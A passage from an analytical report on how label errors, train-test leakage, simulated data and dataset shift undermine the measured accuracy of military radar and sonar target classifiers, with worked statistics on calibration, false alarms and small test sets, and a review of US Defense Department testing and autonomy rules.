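Systematic errors are worse because a classifier can learn them. Suppose 5% of the vehicles in a collection are T-64s, all labelled T-72. A classifier trained on these labels calls T-64s T-72s, which the test counts as correct, and a classifier that recognised the T-64s would score lower. If the first classifier agrees with 95% of the labels for every kind of vehicle, its measured accuracy is 0.95 but its true accuracy is only about 0.90. The share of wrong labels is the same as before, but the score is now five points too high instead of five points too low.

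Leakage turns isolated label errors into systematic ones by putting the same error in both training and test data. If a tanker broadcasts "cargo" as its type, all its clips are mislabelled. A random split puts some of them in each set, so the network learns to classify that ship as cargo and is marked correct when it repeats the mistake in the test. If all of a ship's clips stay in the same set, a network that correctly identifies the tanker in the test is marked wrong, so the error lowers the score as a random one would. But no split can reveal the mislabelled T-64s, because the same mistake appears in every set.

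To find such errors, a developer has to check a sample of labels against better evidence, such as the log of an exercise or a photograph of the ship. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten errors, and the estimated error rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Combat footage seldom comes with such evidence, since no one may have been close enough to the vehicle to confirm what it was.

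## Which errors developers report and which stay unexamined

Developers of simulated training data usually describe what their simulators leave out, and some measure the effect. Makers of measured datasets have overlooked more, and other researchers found that classifiers trained on the data were recognising grass or individual ships. Some errors, such as a wrong guess about how a submarine crew reacts, may never be reported in public sources.

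### Eight sources of error

Developers report and measure some errors and report others without measuring them. Outsiders find a third group later, and nobody can check a fourth from the public record. The same source of error can fall into different groups in different projects, so the table classifies each source by its best-documented case.

| Source of error | Group | Evidence | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
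| Simulator physics | Stated and measured | Camus and colleagues list what MOCEM and Salsa leave out. With the same vehicle models, the two differed by nearly six points on MSTAR. | Training radar classifiers on simulated images |
| Object model | Stated but not measured | The same team lists faults such as a bulldozer 30 cm too long, but not what each one costs in accuracy. | Training radar classifiers on simulated images |
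| Background | Found later by outsiders | Schumacher and Rosenbach warned about MSTAR in 2004. Shaya measured the effect in ATRNet-STAR. | Classifiers that recognise the background or the viewing angle |
| Viewing angle | Stated and measured | Liu and colleagues tested networks on missing angles and headings. Shaya later found the extra loss caused by a partly filled library. | Classifiers that recognise the background or the viewing angle |
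| Environment | Stated and measured, but for submarine sonar only in simulation | Kuijf and colleagues tested classifiers in simulated waters that were absent from training. | Simulated sonar echoes and submarine encounters |
| Leakage | Found later by outsiders | On VTUAD, Hashemi and colleagues' network scored 89% with leakage and 42% without. | Test sets that overlap with training data or carry wrong labels |
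| Labels | Stated but not measured | Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled clips remain. Public accounts of combat footage give no error rate. | Test sets that overlap with training data or carry wrong labels |
| Opponent's behaviour | Impossible to check | The Chinese 95% result depends on simulated escape tactics, with no public record of real ones to compare. | Simulated sonar echoes and submarine encounters |

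Even the measured entries cover only part of the error. The best classifier trained on both MOCEM and Salsa images misclassified 12% of MSTAR's test images, and the experiments don't show how many of those mistakes came from wrong reflections and how many from wrong vehicle models.

Measuring how much a faulty vehicle model harms a classifier's performance would be fairly easy. A developer could simulate the bulldozer once at its true length and once 30 cm too long, train a classifier on each set, and test both on the same measured images. Salsa is fast enough that most of the work would go into correcting the vehicle model.

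### Three cases of poor disclosure

An outsider can check a sonar classifier for leakage only if the developer publishes the training and test split. In *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity*, a 2024 paper on a new type of network, Xie and colleagues remark that almost no previous work on underwater recognition had disclosed its splits. They give no count, so this is an informed impression.

Without an official split between training and test data, it is hard to tell whether a new method is better. Xie and colleagues' best score on DeepShip was 79.6%, compared with 77.5% for a network from the team that created the dataset. Hashemi and colleagues later found a 12-point difference between two ways of splitting DeepShip, so the two-point lead could easily come from the split. Xie and colleagues call the earlier methods "advanced" rather than "state of the art" because nobody can rank them fairly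 without an official split.

The new network's developers published their own splits for DeepShip and ShipsEar, listing each recording, and the lists show that some of their scores are based on very few recordings. The ShipsEar test set has 21 recordings in nine classes, and four of the classes have only one recording each. The network classified nearly 100% of the dredger clips correctly, but all of those clips came from a single recording.

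The same paper reports 98.2% on a private dataset from Thousand Island Lake in China, with 330 minutes of speedboat recordings and 285 minutes of an "experimental vessel". The team published no split for this dataset, and its description omits the number of boats. If each class contains only one or two boats, the network may have learned to recognise those boats instead of their types, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

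ATRNet-STAR's published size of 194,324 images is also misleading, because it counts every image twice. Shaya found 97,375 images in one coordinate system in the public release, and does not explain why this is 213 more than half the published total. The published figure makes the dataset look 28 times as large as MSTAR's standard training and test sets combined, when it is 14 times as large.

The double count doesn't inflate Shaya's scores, because the splits in those experiments contain only one version of each image. But a developer who pooled all 194,324 images and randomly assigned 70% of them to training would create a serious leak, because about 70% of the test images would have their other version in the training set.

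The collection details that might explain why the ground in an MSTAR image predicts which vehicle is in it are still not public. An outsider would need to know where each vehicle stood, and when and in what order the radar imaged them. At least some records survived, because SAMPLE's makers used them to prepare their vehicle models, but it is unclear whether those records include the vehicles' positions.

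Developers can measure reliance on the background without such records. Shaya recommends publishing every accuracy figure alongside the accuracies of two other networks, one trained on the background alone and one on the vehicle alone, which takes two extra training runs. For tests at a new viewing angle, developers should also report the gap to the nearest training angle and whether they kept the amount of training data the same.

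### Failures that are certain to happen but hard to predict

*Known Unknowns*, a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what happens when data problems survive testing (Holland Michel 2021). It argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Data collected in war often do not meet these standards, because conditions are harsh and changeable and the enemy interferes. The system will therefore sometimes fail in ways that nobody can predict individually, which Holland Michel calls "known unknowns".

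Some uncertainty of this kind exists even without dataset shift. If a classifier gets 2% of vehicles wrong and its errors are independent, it will make about ten errors in 500 vehicles. The chance that it makes none is about 1 in 24,000. The developer can predict roughly how many vehicles the classifier will get wrong, but not which ones. After a shift, the developer can't predict the number either. Shaya's network got 3% of images wrong in the scenes it was trained on and 77% wrong in new scenes.

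In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, Holland Michel describes the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for several errors in the table. For example, a developer can calculate a gap in viewing angles before the aircraft takes off. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes the problem more cautiously, as accepting some degree of error without knowing exactly what the error will be. Developers can often predict and test for a type of error, even if they can't predict the individual mistake.

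*Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a UNIDIR introduction for diplomats and policymakers, lists the benefits of synthetic data as variety, close control over each attribute, automatic labelling and low cost. Deng lists the reality gap as the first risk, and adds that synthetic data can copy and amplify biases in the data they were modelled on and that too much of them can make a classifier worse. The lobster-trap experiments and Systematic's tests with rendered vehicles are consistent with the last point.

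Synthetic images can also help find errors. Deng describes an experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a classifier did worst on images taken from directly above people, buildings or tanks, and improved as the camera moved to a lower angle. The researchers suspected that the classifier had trained mainly on pictures taken from the ground. A developer with a simulator can run this kind of test at every angle, but the result also depends on how realistic the images are.

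Deng also cites an interview with Tim Watson, a professor who contributed to the primer. Watson suggested that people may be more willing to set up procedures for checking synthetic data because they generally trust it less than real data. The table gives this some support. Outsiders found the background and leakage problems in measured datasets, while developers reported the faults of their own simulators. But a team that writes a paper about a simulator has to discuss its realism, so the papers may make simulator developers look more candid than they are.

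In its seminar report *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (2024), UNIDIR calls synthetic data "no panacea" and warns that they may worsen many of the problems they are supposed to solve.

### Approving a simulation for a particular use

Armed forces also use simulations to train crews, plan operations and test weapons, and the United States has a formal procedure for approving them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines its three parts:

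- Verification establishes whether the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications.
- Validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use.
- Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

Under these definitions, a simulator like MOCEM could pass verification even though it leaves out reflections that don't fit its catalogue of shapes, if its specification calls for that catalogue. Validation would compare its images with measured ones and might show that the missing reflections matter. An official could still accredit the simulator for a use that the missing reflections don't affect.

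The instruction does not mention AI, but it ties both validation and accreditation to a specific intended use, so approval for training crews does not cover training classifiers. Suppose a sonar simulator adds the same faint hiss to every submarine echo. A trainee learning when to report a contact probably won't notice, and the simulator may be adequate for the course. But a network trained on its output could learn to recognise the hiss and then miss real submarines, whose echoes lack it.

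A simulation can also be better for training a classifier than for training people. ADASCA randomly deletes bright points from each vehicle, which may help a network but would be a poor way to teach an analyst what a tank looks like.

The Department of Defense requires a written record of each approval of a simulation. The record must state the simulation's version and intended use, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the known limitations and assumptions, and who made the decision. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. Someone in a US programme is therefore responsible for checking the simulated opponent's behaviour, but the agency can only compare it with what it knows about foreign crews.

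The instruction lets the programme set the depth of the checks, in proportion to the importance and risk of the decision. It describes methods for estimating a simulation's uncertainty but does not require them. A simulator could therefore be accredited to produce training images without anyone measuring how well a classifier trained on them works on real images.

Rules for simulations that replace live tests are stricter. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires testers to verify and validate a simulation for the conditions they want to evaluate, and to review any earlier approval for the new use. They must also compare the simulation with live data and calculate the statistical confidence in its results. But the manual applies to simulations that supply official test results, so it generally doesn't cover those that only produce training images.

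### US rules on datasets in 2026

The main US rules on training data for military classifiers come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of systems that use AI. It requires programmes to document how they prepared each dataset, as well as its quality, suitability and limitations. The manual focuses on classifiers and other systems that learn from labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI.

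The manual requires an independent test set that the developers never receive, in addition to the usual training, validation and test sets. This set must represent operational conditions, include unfamiliar examples and grow more comprehensive over time. If testers withhold it as required, developers can't tune a classifier to it the way they can with a public test set such as MSTAR's.

The manual leaves two gaps. It requires the independent set to have "no common instance" with the other sets, but the rule does not define an instance. Two different clips from one ship's passage could count as separate instances, which would allow the kind of leakage that Hashemi and colleagues measured. The independent set may also be entirely synthetic. If the same simulator produced the training data, a good score would be no evidence about the reality gap. Testers could close both gaps by keeping each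 ship or vehicle in only one set and including measured data in the independent set. The requirement to represent operational conditions gives them a reason to do so.

Both manuals implement DoD Instruction 5000.98, which was probably still in force in mid-2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists major changes up to April 2026 and shows no replacement. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a testing instruction online in July 2026 that still cites 5000.98 and two related manuals. There is less evidence that the simulation rules in Instruction 5000.61 were still in force, but a guidebook on testing autonomous systems from the Department of Defense (2025) lists 5000.61 among the relevant policies.

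The department's test policies may change. In December 2025 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made 13 recommendations for revising them, including more use of digital twins, which are simulated counterparts of real systems. The department accepted seven in full and five in part. Relying more on digital twins would make careful validation more important.

### Datasheets and data cards

Civilian researchers have developed standard forms for describing a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first released in 2018, proposes a form modelled on the sheets that list an electronic component's properties and limits. A datasheet explains why the makers created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Data cards, which Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google proposed in 2022, are shorter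 summaries for readers with different levels of expertise.

A datasheet records details such as how many examples the dataset contains, whether any are redundant or related, and whether its makers recommend a split. Complete datasheets would have prevented the confusion over ATRNet-STAR's size and given sonar researchers a common split. A datasheet for simulated images would also need the simulator's version and settings, and the origin and known errors of each 3D model.

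Datasheets depend on what a dataset's makers know and think worth recording. MSTAR's makers may not have realised that a classifier could identify the vehicles from the ground around them. If so, no datasheet would have made them report the problem, but a list of where each vehicle stood would still have helped other researchers find it.

In the United States, Manual 5000.101 requires documentation that covers many of the same topics. Its documentation clause does not prescribe a format, such as a datasheet or data card, or call for publication. Programmes can therefore comply with records that vary widely in detail and that outsiders may never see.

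### Secrecy and what outsiders can conclude

Developers can fairly reply that they have good reason to keep these records secret, since a list of the angles at which a classifier fails would help an enemy decide how to position its tanks. Internal records may also be better than published ones. A US programme that follows the manual, for example, has a test set its developers have never seen.

Internal records may also be worse than public ones. Deng cites a 2020 survey in which only 32% of civilian staff and 13% of active-duty personnel at the US Department of Defense said their agency had systems to label data effectively. The survey is old and measures opinions, but it gives little reason to assume that secret labels are more accurate than public ones.

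Synthetic data can also reveal secrets. The defence company Thales (2026) claims in a white paper that high-fidelity synthetic data let developers model systems without risking operational security. That may be true of a generic truck in the snow, but a simulation that accurately reproduces a particular tank's radar echo gives away much the same information as a recording of it. Deng warns that diffusion models protect private training data less well than other image generators, so images from a model trained on secret photographs may need protection too.

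Outsiders can't conclude from a missing error rate that a classifier is good or bad. But published experiments show which errors to expect from common methods, such as an inflated test score when a navy splits its clips at random between training and test sets.

Secrecy doesn't make an unsupported number more reliable. Ukraine's defence ministry may have sound evidence that its system finds 70% of enemy targets, but until it explains how it measured that rate, outsiders can't use the figure to compare the system with another. Outsiders also can't judge Camus and colleagues' blind trial without its figures.

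Without revealing what a vehicle looks like to a sensor, developers could report whether they kept all recordings of each ship on the same side of the train-test split, whether the final test included measured data, and how many labels they had checked against better evidence. They could also publish Shaya's background-only score without releasing the images. Outsiders could take a high score as a sign of a possible shortcut.

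Keeping the data secret also means that fewer people can look for mistakes. Schumacher and Rosenbach were able to test MSTAR because the US Air Force had released it. If a secret dataset has the same flaw, someone with access has to think to test for it.

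## How far data quality limits trust in a classifier's output

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental missile-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had done well with one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25% of the time. Simpson, who blamed the training data, was worried less by the low accuracy than by the fact that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

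The public account leaves out the program's name, the number of test images, what counted as a right answer, and whether the training data were measured or simulated. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change lowered the accuracy. The change in angle alone might have been enough. Shaya's radar networks averaged 26% accuracy when the depression angle differed by 45 degrees from the nearest training angle. But those networks had to choose among 40 vehicles, and the Air Force program may not have used radar.

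### Confidence and calibration

A neural network gives each class a raw score z. The program usually converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A softmax classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. If there are two classes and their scores before softmax are 4 apart, the confidence is 0.98, whether or not the training data included anything like the image.

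Calibration is agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier gets 90% of its answers right when its confidence is 0.9. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence, for example from 0.8 to 0.9, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

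ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and 24 are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. If Simpson's 90% was an average confidence, the program's ECE was at least 0.65, since only 25% of its answers were right. He may instead have meant that 90% of the answers counted as confident. In that case, at least 65% of all answers were both confident and wrong, and at most 28% of the confident answers were right.

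Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant T before the scores are converted to confidences. With T = 2, the score gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.98. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses T using labelled validation data, so the correction becomes less reliable as the readings in use differ more from those data.

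Calibration on simulated images can therefore fail on measured ones. For example, a pattern of bright points might come from a T-72 in 90% of simulated cases and from a T-62 in the other 10%. A confidence of 0.9 in "T-72" is then correct for simulated images. If real T-62s produce the pattern more often than simulated ones do, T-72s might account for only 60% of the measured cases and T-62s for 40%. The network still returns 0.9, because the pattern is the same. Labelled measured images would reveal the error, and choosing a single constant takes far fewer of them than training a network. But a constant chosen using images taken at an oblique angle could be just as wrong for images taken from overhead.

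### What 15 correct answers prove

Measured test sets for military objects can be tiny. TNO's test with dummy munitions, for example, included only 15 measured images of the solid cylinder. Suppose a classifier gets all 15 images in such a test right. If its true accuracy is a and the images are independent, the chance of a perfect result is a¹⁵. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the accuracy at which that chance falls to 5%:

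a = 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.82.

A classifier that gets almost one object in five wrong could therefore still achieve this perfect score. A single mistake in the 15 would lower the bound to about 72%. To support a claim of at least 95% accuracy, a classifier would need 59 correct answers out of 59, and for at least 99% it would need 299 out of 299.

Images from the same pass of a sensor are rarely independent. If the 15 images came from three passes, and the classifier got the images from each pass either all right or all wrong, the test would amount to three results. The lower bound would then be 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. Even that figure would apply only to similar objects in similar water.

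### When targets are rare

The first calculation concerned how often a classifier is right overall, but an operator who receives an alarm needs to know how often alarms are right. That depends on how common targets are, as the earlier example of tanks on a road showed. Suppose one sonar contact in 1,000 is a target, and the classifier flags 90% of targets and 5% of everything else. Among 100,000 contacts, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

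Training sets usually have a very different mix of targets and clutter. In TNO's munitions experiment, at least two thirds of the training examples were targets. Matching the proportion above would be impractical, since a set with 1,000 targets would need 999,000 pieces of clutter. But a network trained mostly on targets can learn that most contacts are targets, and its confidence will then be too high at sea.

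If the targets and clutter themselves look the same in use as in training, a developer can correct for the change in their proportions:

correct odds = stated odds × (odds of a target in use / odds of a target in training).

If a classifier is calibrated on equal numbers of targets and clutter, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a contact is a target. If only one contact in 1,000 is a target, the correct odds are 9 × 1/999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. If the training set has two targets for every piece of clutter, the correction is about twice as large, unless the training program has already rebalanced the classes. Adjusting for proportions could not have fixed the Air Force program's failure, because the missiles themselves looked different from above.

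For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that it had reached that rate, a classifier would have to process about 3,300 independent pieces of clutter without a false alarm. TNO's test was designed to compare simulated with measured echoes and had only 153 pieces, so a navy could not use it to estimate the false alarm rate in the field.

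### Agreement with analysts

US Army officials say they want to raise agreement between AI and human assessments to as high as 90% to 95%, the news site Dagens reported in February 2026. The report followed Dynamic Front, an exercise in Europe where soldiers tried a beta version of the Army's own system. Besides classifying images, the system links reports of things like shipping movements and power cuts. Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the Army's 2nd Multi-Domain Task Force, said a war in Europe might require his side to process 1,500 targets a day, more than people could handle.

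Agreement would equal accuracy only if the analysts were always right. Let h be the analysts' accuracy, a the system's accuracy and g the rate at which their answers match. Whenever the answers match, both are right or both are wrong, so the two accuracies can differ by no more than the rate of disagreement:

h − (1 − g) ≤ a ≤ h + (1 − g).

If the analysts are right about 85% of targets and the system agrees with them 95% of the time, the system's accuracy is between 80% and 90%. At 1,500 targets a day, the analysts and the system would both give the same wrong answer on 150 to 225 of them, and no disagreement would reveal those errors. A perfect system would agree with these analysts only 85% of the time, so it would miss the Army's goal.

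Agreement between analysts and the system can also rise without the system improving. Jatho and Kroll (2022), a US naval officer and a computer scientist, warn in *Artificial Intelligence* of automation dependency, in which people stop looking for information that would contradict a machine. Analysts who see the system's answer before forming their own are likely to agree with it more often. Dagens reports that analysts review the output at several stages, but not whether they first judge the targets independently. Agreement between independent judgements is still a useful early check, because a sudden fall would show that something had changed. To measure accuracy, the Army would need targets whose identity it had established in some other way, such as from an exercise log.

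### Catching unfamiliar readings

A program could avoid some errors if it could detect readings unlike its training data and withhold an answer. One common method compares the network's internal representation of a new image with those of the training images, and flags the image if the nearest ones are too far away. The developer might set the limit so that the method flags 5% of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images it will catch is much harder to know, because it depends on which ones turn up, and the developer probably doesn't have examples of them all, since any available examples could have been used for training.

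Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that checks can catch a classifier's errors. In Shaya's partial-library experiment, some vehicles had no training images from a steep angle, and networks usually mistook them for vehicles that did. The training data contained plenty of images of other vehicles from that angle, so a check for unusual images might well have missed the problem too, although Shaya did not test one. Hashemi and colleagues tried to predict a ship-noise classifier's errors from the ship's distance, but did barely better than if they had always predicted that the classifier was correct.

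A program can also use the recorded viewing angle. Shaya proposes deferring to an analyst when the angle gap is large, so the program would calculate that gap for each candidate vehicle. This needs no new network, but the experiment did not test the rule.

The choice of candidate vehicles matters a great deal. If the program checked only the vehicle that the network named, then at the largest gap in Shaya's experiment it would send an analyst mainly images that the classifier had got right. The networks gave a library vehicle's name to 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles. The program would find no gap for those names, so it would defer only the other 10.5%. Most of those would be correct answers, because the networks identified 9.0% of all the missing-vehicle images correctly.

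Checking every vehicle in the library avoids this fault, but the program would then defer every image taken at that angle. The library has no images of ten of the 40 vehicles at that angle, and any new image could show one of those ten. A workable version would have to narrow the list of possible vehicles first, perhaps by measuring the vehicle's length, and developers would need to test how often that step removed the correct one.

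Deferral also takes time that armed forces may not have. If a system deferred a tenth of Pickler's 1,500 daily targets and each one took an analyst ten minutes, the work would take 25 analyst-hours a day. Several analysts could manage that, but not the 125 hours needed if a move to new terrain made half the images unfamiliar and the system deferred them all.

### Tested conditions, field trials and retraining

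Restricting a classifier to the conditions in which it has done well is simpler, provided someone can check those conditions before using it. Depression angle is a good candidate for such a restriction, since Shaya's networks lost 15 to 20 percentage points for each 15-degree step away from the training angle. But the dataset has only 15-degree steps, so it doesn't show whether a classifier would still be safe to use at a gap of 5 degrees.

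Narrow uses may also make errors easier to notice. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, an official with the Air Force's battle-network programmes, argues that operators with a narrow task still have a good sense of what the results should look like and can check the AI's work. That seems reasonable for a count of aircraft on a known airfield, but less convincing for a sonar echo that nobody can interpret by eye.

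Other limits depend on facts that the classifier's users don't have. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times in 2026 considered autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". This is a practitioner's opinion without an error rate, but it is consistent with the weakness of training data that comes from vehicles someone has already found. An operator can tell whether it is night or snowing, but not whether a wood contains a well-hidden tank or how many vehicles the enemy has decided to hide.

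Field trials can expose problems like these before the software is used in war. The Air Force test did so when someone tried the program from a new angle and it failed. An exercise such as Dynamic Front offers realistic workloads and, if organisers log every vehicle's position, reliable labels. But the vehicles mostly belong to the forces taking part, and even a large set of images may show only a few different vehicles. Dagens gives no accuracy figure for the 2026 trial, so outsiders know that soldiers used the software but not how often it was wrong.

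Performance may also change after a successful trial. In a January 2026 report on federal AI purchases, GAO listed concerns that vendors may train models on flawed data and that performance may degrade over time. The obvious remedy is to retrain models on operational data, which is largely why Ukraine's data platforms exist, but retraining does not always help. When Tyagi further trained a ship-recognition method on 90 ships from a new location, the method did no better on other ships there, although the test was small.

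Operational data also lack correct labels for the targets a classifier misses, and retraining can make this problem worse. In the sonar example, the classifier raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 targets and misses ten. Analysts who check only the alarms will produce accurate labels for the 90 targets and for thousands of false alarms. The ten missed targets remain unlabelled, or enter the next training set as clutter, and the new classifier learns to miss them again. A navy can reduce this problem by having people check a random sample of the contacts that raised no alarm. With ten missed targets in almost 95,000 such contacts, finding one would take about 9,500 checks on average. Collecting targets that another sensor has found independently would take less work.

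Someone also has to notice that retraining is needed. In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, reports that six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, a team that has not planned for monitoring is unlikely to be collecting the records it will need for retraining.

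### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the central US policy on autonomous weapons. It calls for realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that a system must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. The military therefore can't simply rely on a classifier's earlier test results after retraining it on new footage.

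According to an official Department of Defense summary, all weapons need extensive testing and review, and autonomous weapons without an exemption also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. A classifier that only suggests targets to a person will generally not need that approval, even if the person nearly always accepts its suggestions.

The directive sets aims, but *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the US news outlet NOTUS, points out that it has no specific testing protocols for AI. The department's separate manual on testing AI systems partly fills that gap by requiring an independent test set. Neither the directive's aims nor the manual's requirement sets a minimum accuracy, and a single minimum for every weapon would make little sense.

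The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews could help because AI testing methods quickly become outdated. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that the short deadline would weaken the rules, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would prevent friendly fire if it compressed testing. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements.

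It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The January 2023 version was still the latest public version in early December 2026, but that is weak evidence that nothing has changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. If people move from making decisions to monitoring them, they will have less time to catch a mistake the classifier makes with high confidence.

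Rules on testing also need people to enforce them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The armed services run most tests themselves, and the office reviews their plans and results. The cut leaves fewer people to check, for example, whether a test set contains the same vehicles as the training set, though it doesn't prove that testing has become worse. A separate office that supports responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ.

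Weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policies. To judge whether a weapon can tell military vehicles from civilian ones, a lawyer needs error rates for the places where the weapon will operate, and a score from one grass field is little help in predicting its error rate in a city.

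Hegseth has shortened this process for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo he signed on 28 September 2026 allows ten days for a legal review once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also requires officials to reuse other organisations' test results and to grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Some details may have changed, because Vincent (2026) reported in November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

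According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of a Pentagon announcement, a service must not repeat the safety review of a system that is set up and used as before, unless a material change has created a new risk. Reusing test results saves time and can be sound, since repeating a blast test on the same gun would add little. For a classifier, though, much depends on what counts as the same use. A turret moved from a desert base to a harbour has the same software and task, but it must distinguish drones from different birds. If officials treat the new surroundings as a material change, the rule allows another review. Otherwise, a dataset shift could pass without one.

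### Beating the available alternative

People make mistakes too, and defenders of military classifiers argue that a classifier only has to do better than whatever forces would use without it. General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, made this argument in a 2021 interview that Jatho and Kroll quote. He said that if a gunner had to recognise 90% of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, he could not imagine a properly trained algorithm failing to beat that. He added that a human would still decide whether the answer was right before firing.

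The sonar example supports part of this case. The classifier reduces 100,000 contacts to 5,085 and keeps 90 of the 100 targets, although 98% of its alarms are false. Analysts who examined 5,085 contacts chosen at random would find about five targets. How accurate a classifier needs to be depends on what happens after an alarm. This one would be valuable for selecting contacts for analysts to examine, but disastrous if its alarms triggered a weapon.

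Delay also carries risks. In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier for the United States than "imperfect alignment". That could be true of a particular system if troops have no other protection from drones. But anyone weighing these risks for a specific weapon still needs to know how often the weapon is likely to be wrong.

Jatho and Kroll reject the comparison with flash cards because a tank gunner must work out what is happening as well as name a vehicle, and because people cope better than classifiers with a dirty lens or a broken video signal. Some of what they wrote about machine vision in 2022 is probably out of date, but their question about averages still applies. They imagine a system that is right 98% of the time and a trained human who is right 88% of the time on the same test scenarios, and ask whether the operator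 can assume the system is also better in the situation at hand.

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on camouflaged vehicles. Suppose 5% of the test vehicles are camouflaged, and the system correctly identifies 70% of those and 99.5% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 98%. If an enemy then camouflages half of its vehicles, the system's accuracy drops to about 85%. A human who recognised 88% of vehicles with or without camouflage would now do better. Real analysts would also find camouflage harder, so the operator can tell whether the system or an analyst would be more accurate only from separate scores for camouflaged vehicles.

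Human review doesn't automatically combine the strengths of people and machines. Jatho and Kroll point out that operators lose skill at a task when a machine usually does it for them, which makes them worse at catching its errors. But they also note that weak chess players with good computer support have beaten both grandmasters and the best programs. They recommend testing people and machines together, and justifying confidence with an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that aircraft and nuclear engineers use to show that a design is safe.

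To make the defenders' case for a particular classifier, testers could give the same measured readings to analysts working alone and to similar analysts working with the classifier, with equal time for both. Neither group should have seen the readings before, and the correct labels should come from evidence neither group has, such as an exercise log. With 200 independent vehicles, a difference such as 98% versus 88% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A trial of that size is manageable for one set of conditions, but testers would need a similar number of vehicles for every condition they wanted to judge separately, including camouflage, and far more clutter to measure false alarms.

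They would also need data from actual use, because an exercise can't include every vehicle or trick an enemy has. Investigations of past strikes are one of the few independent sources on what a weapon hit. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and the civilian casualty assessment team at US Central Command from ten people to one.
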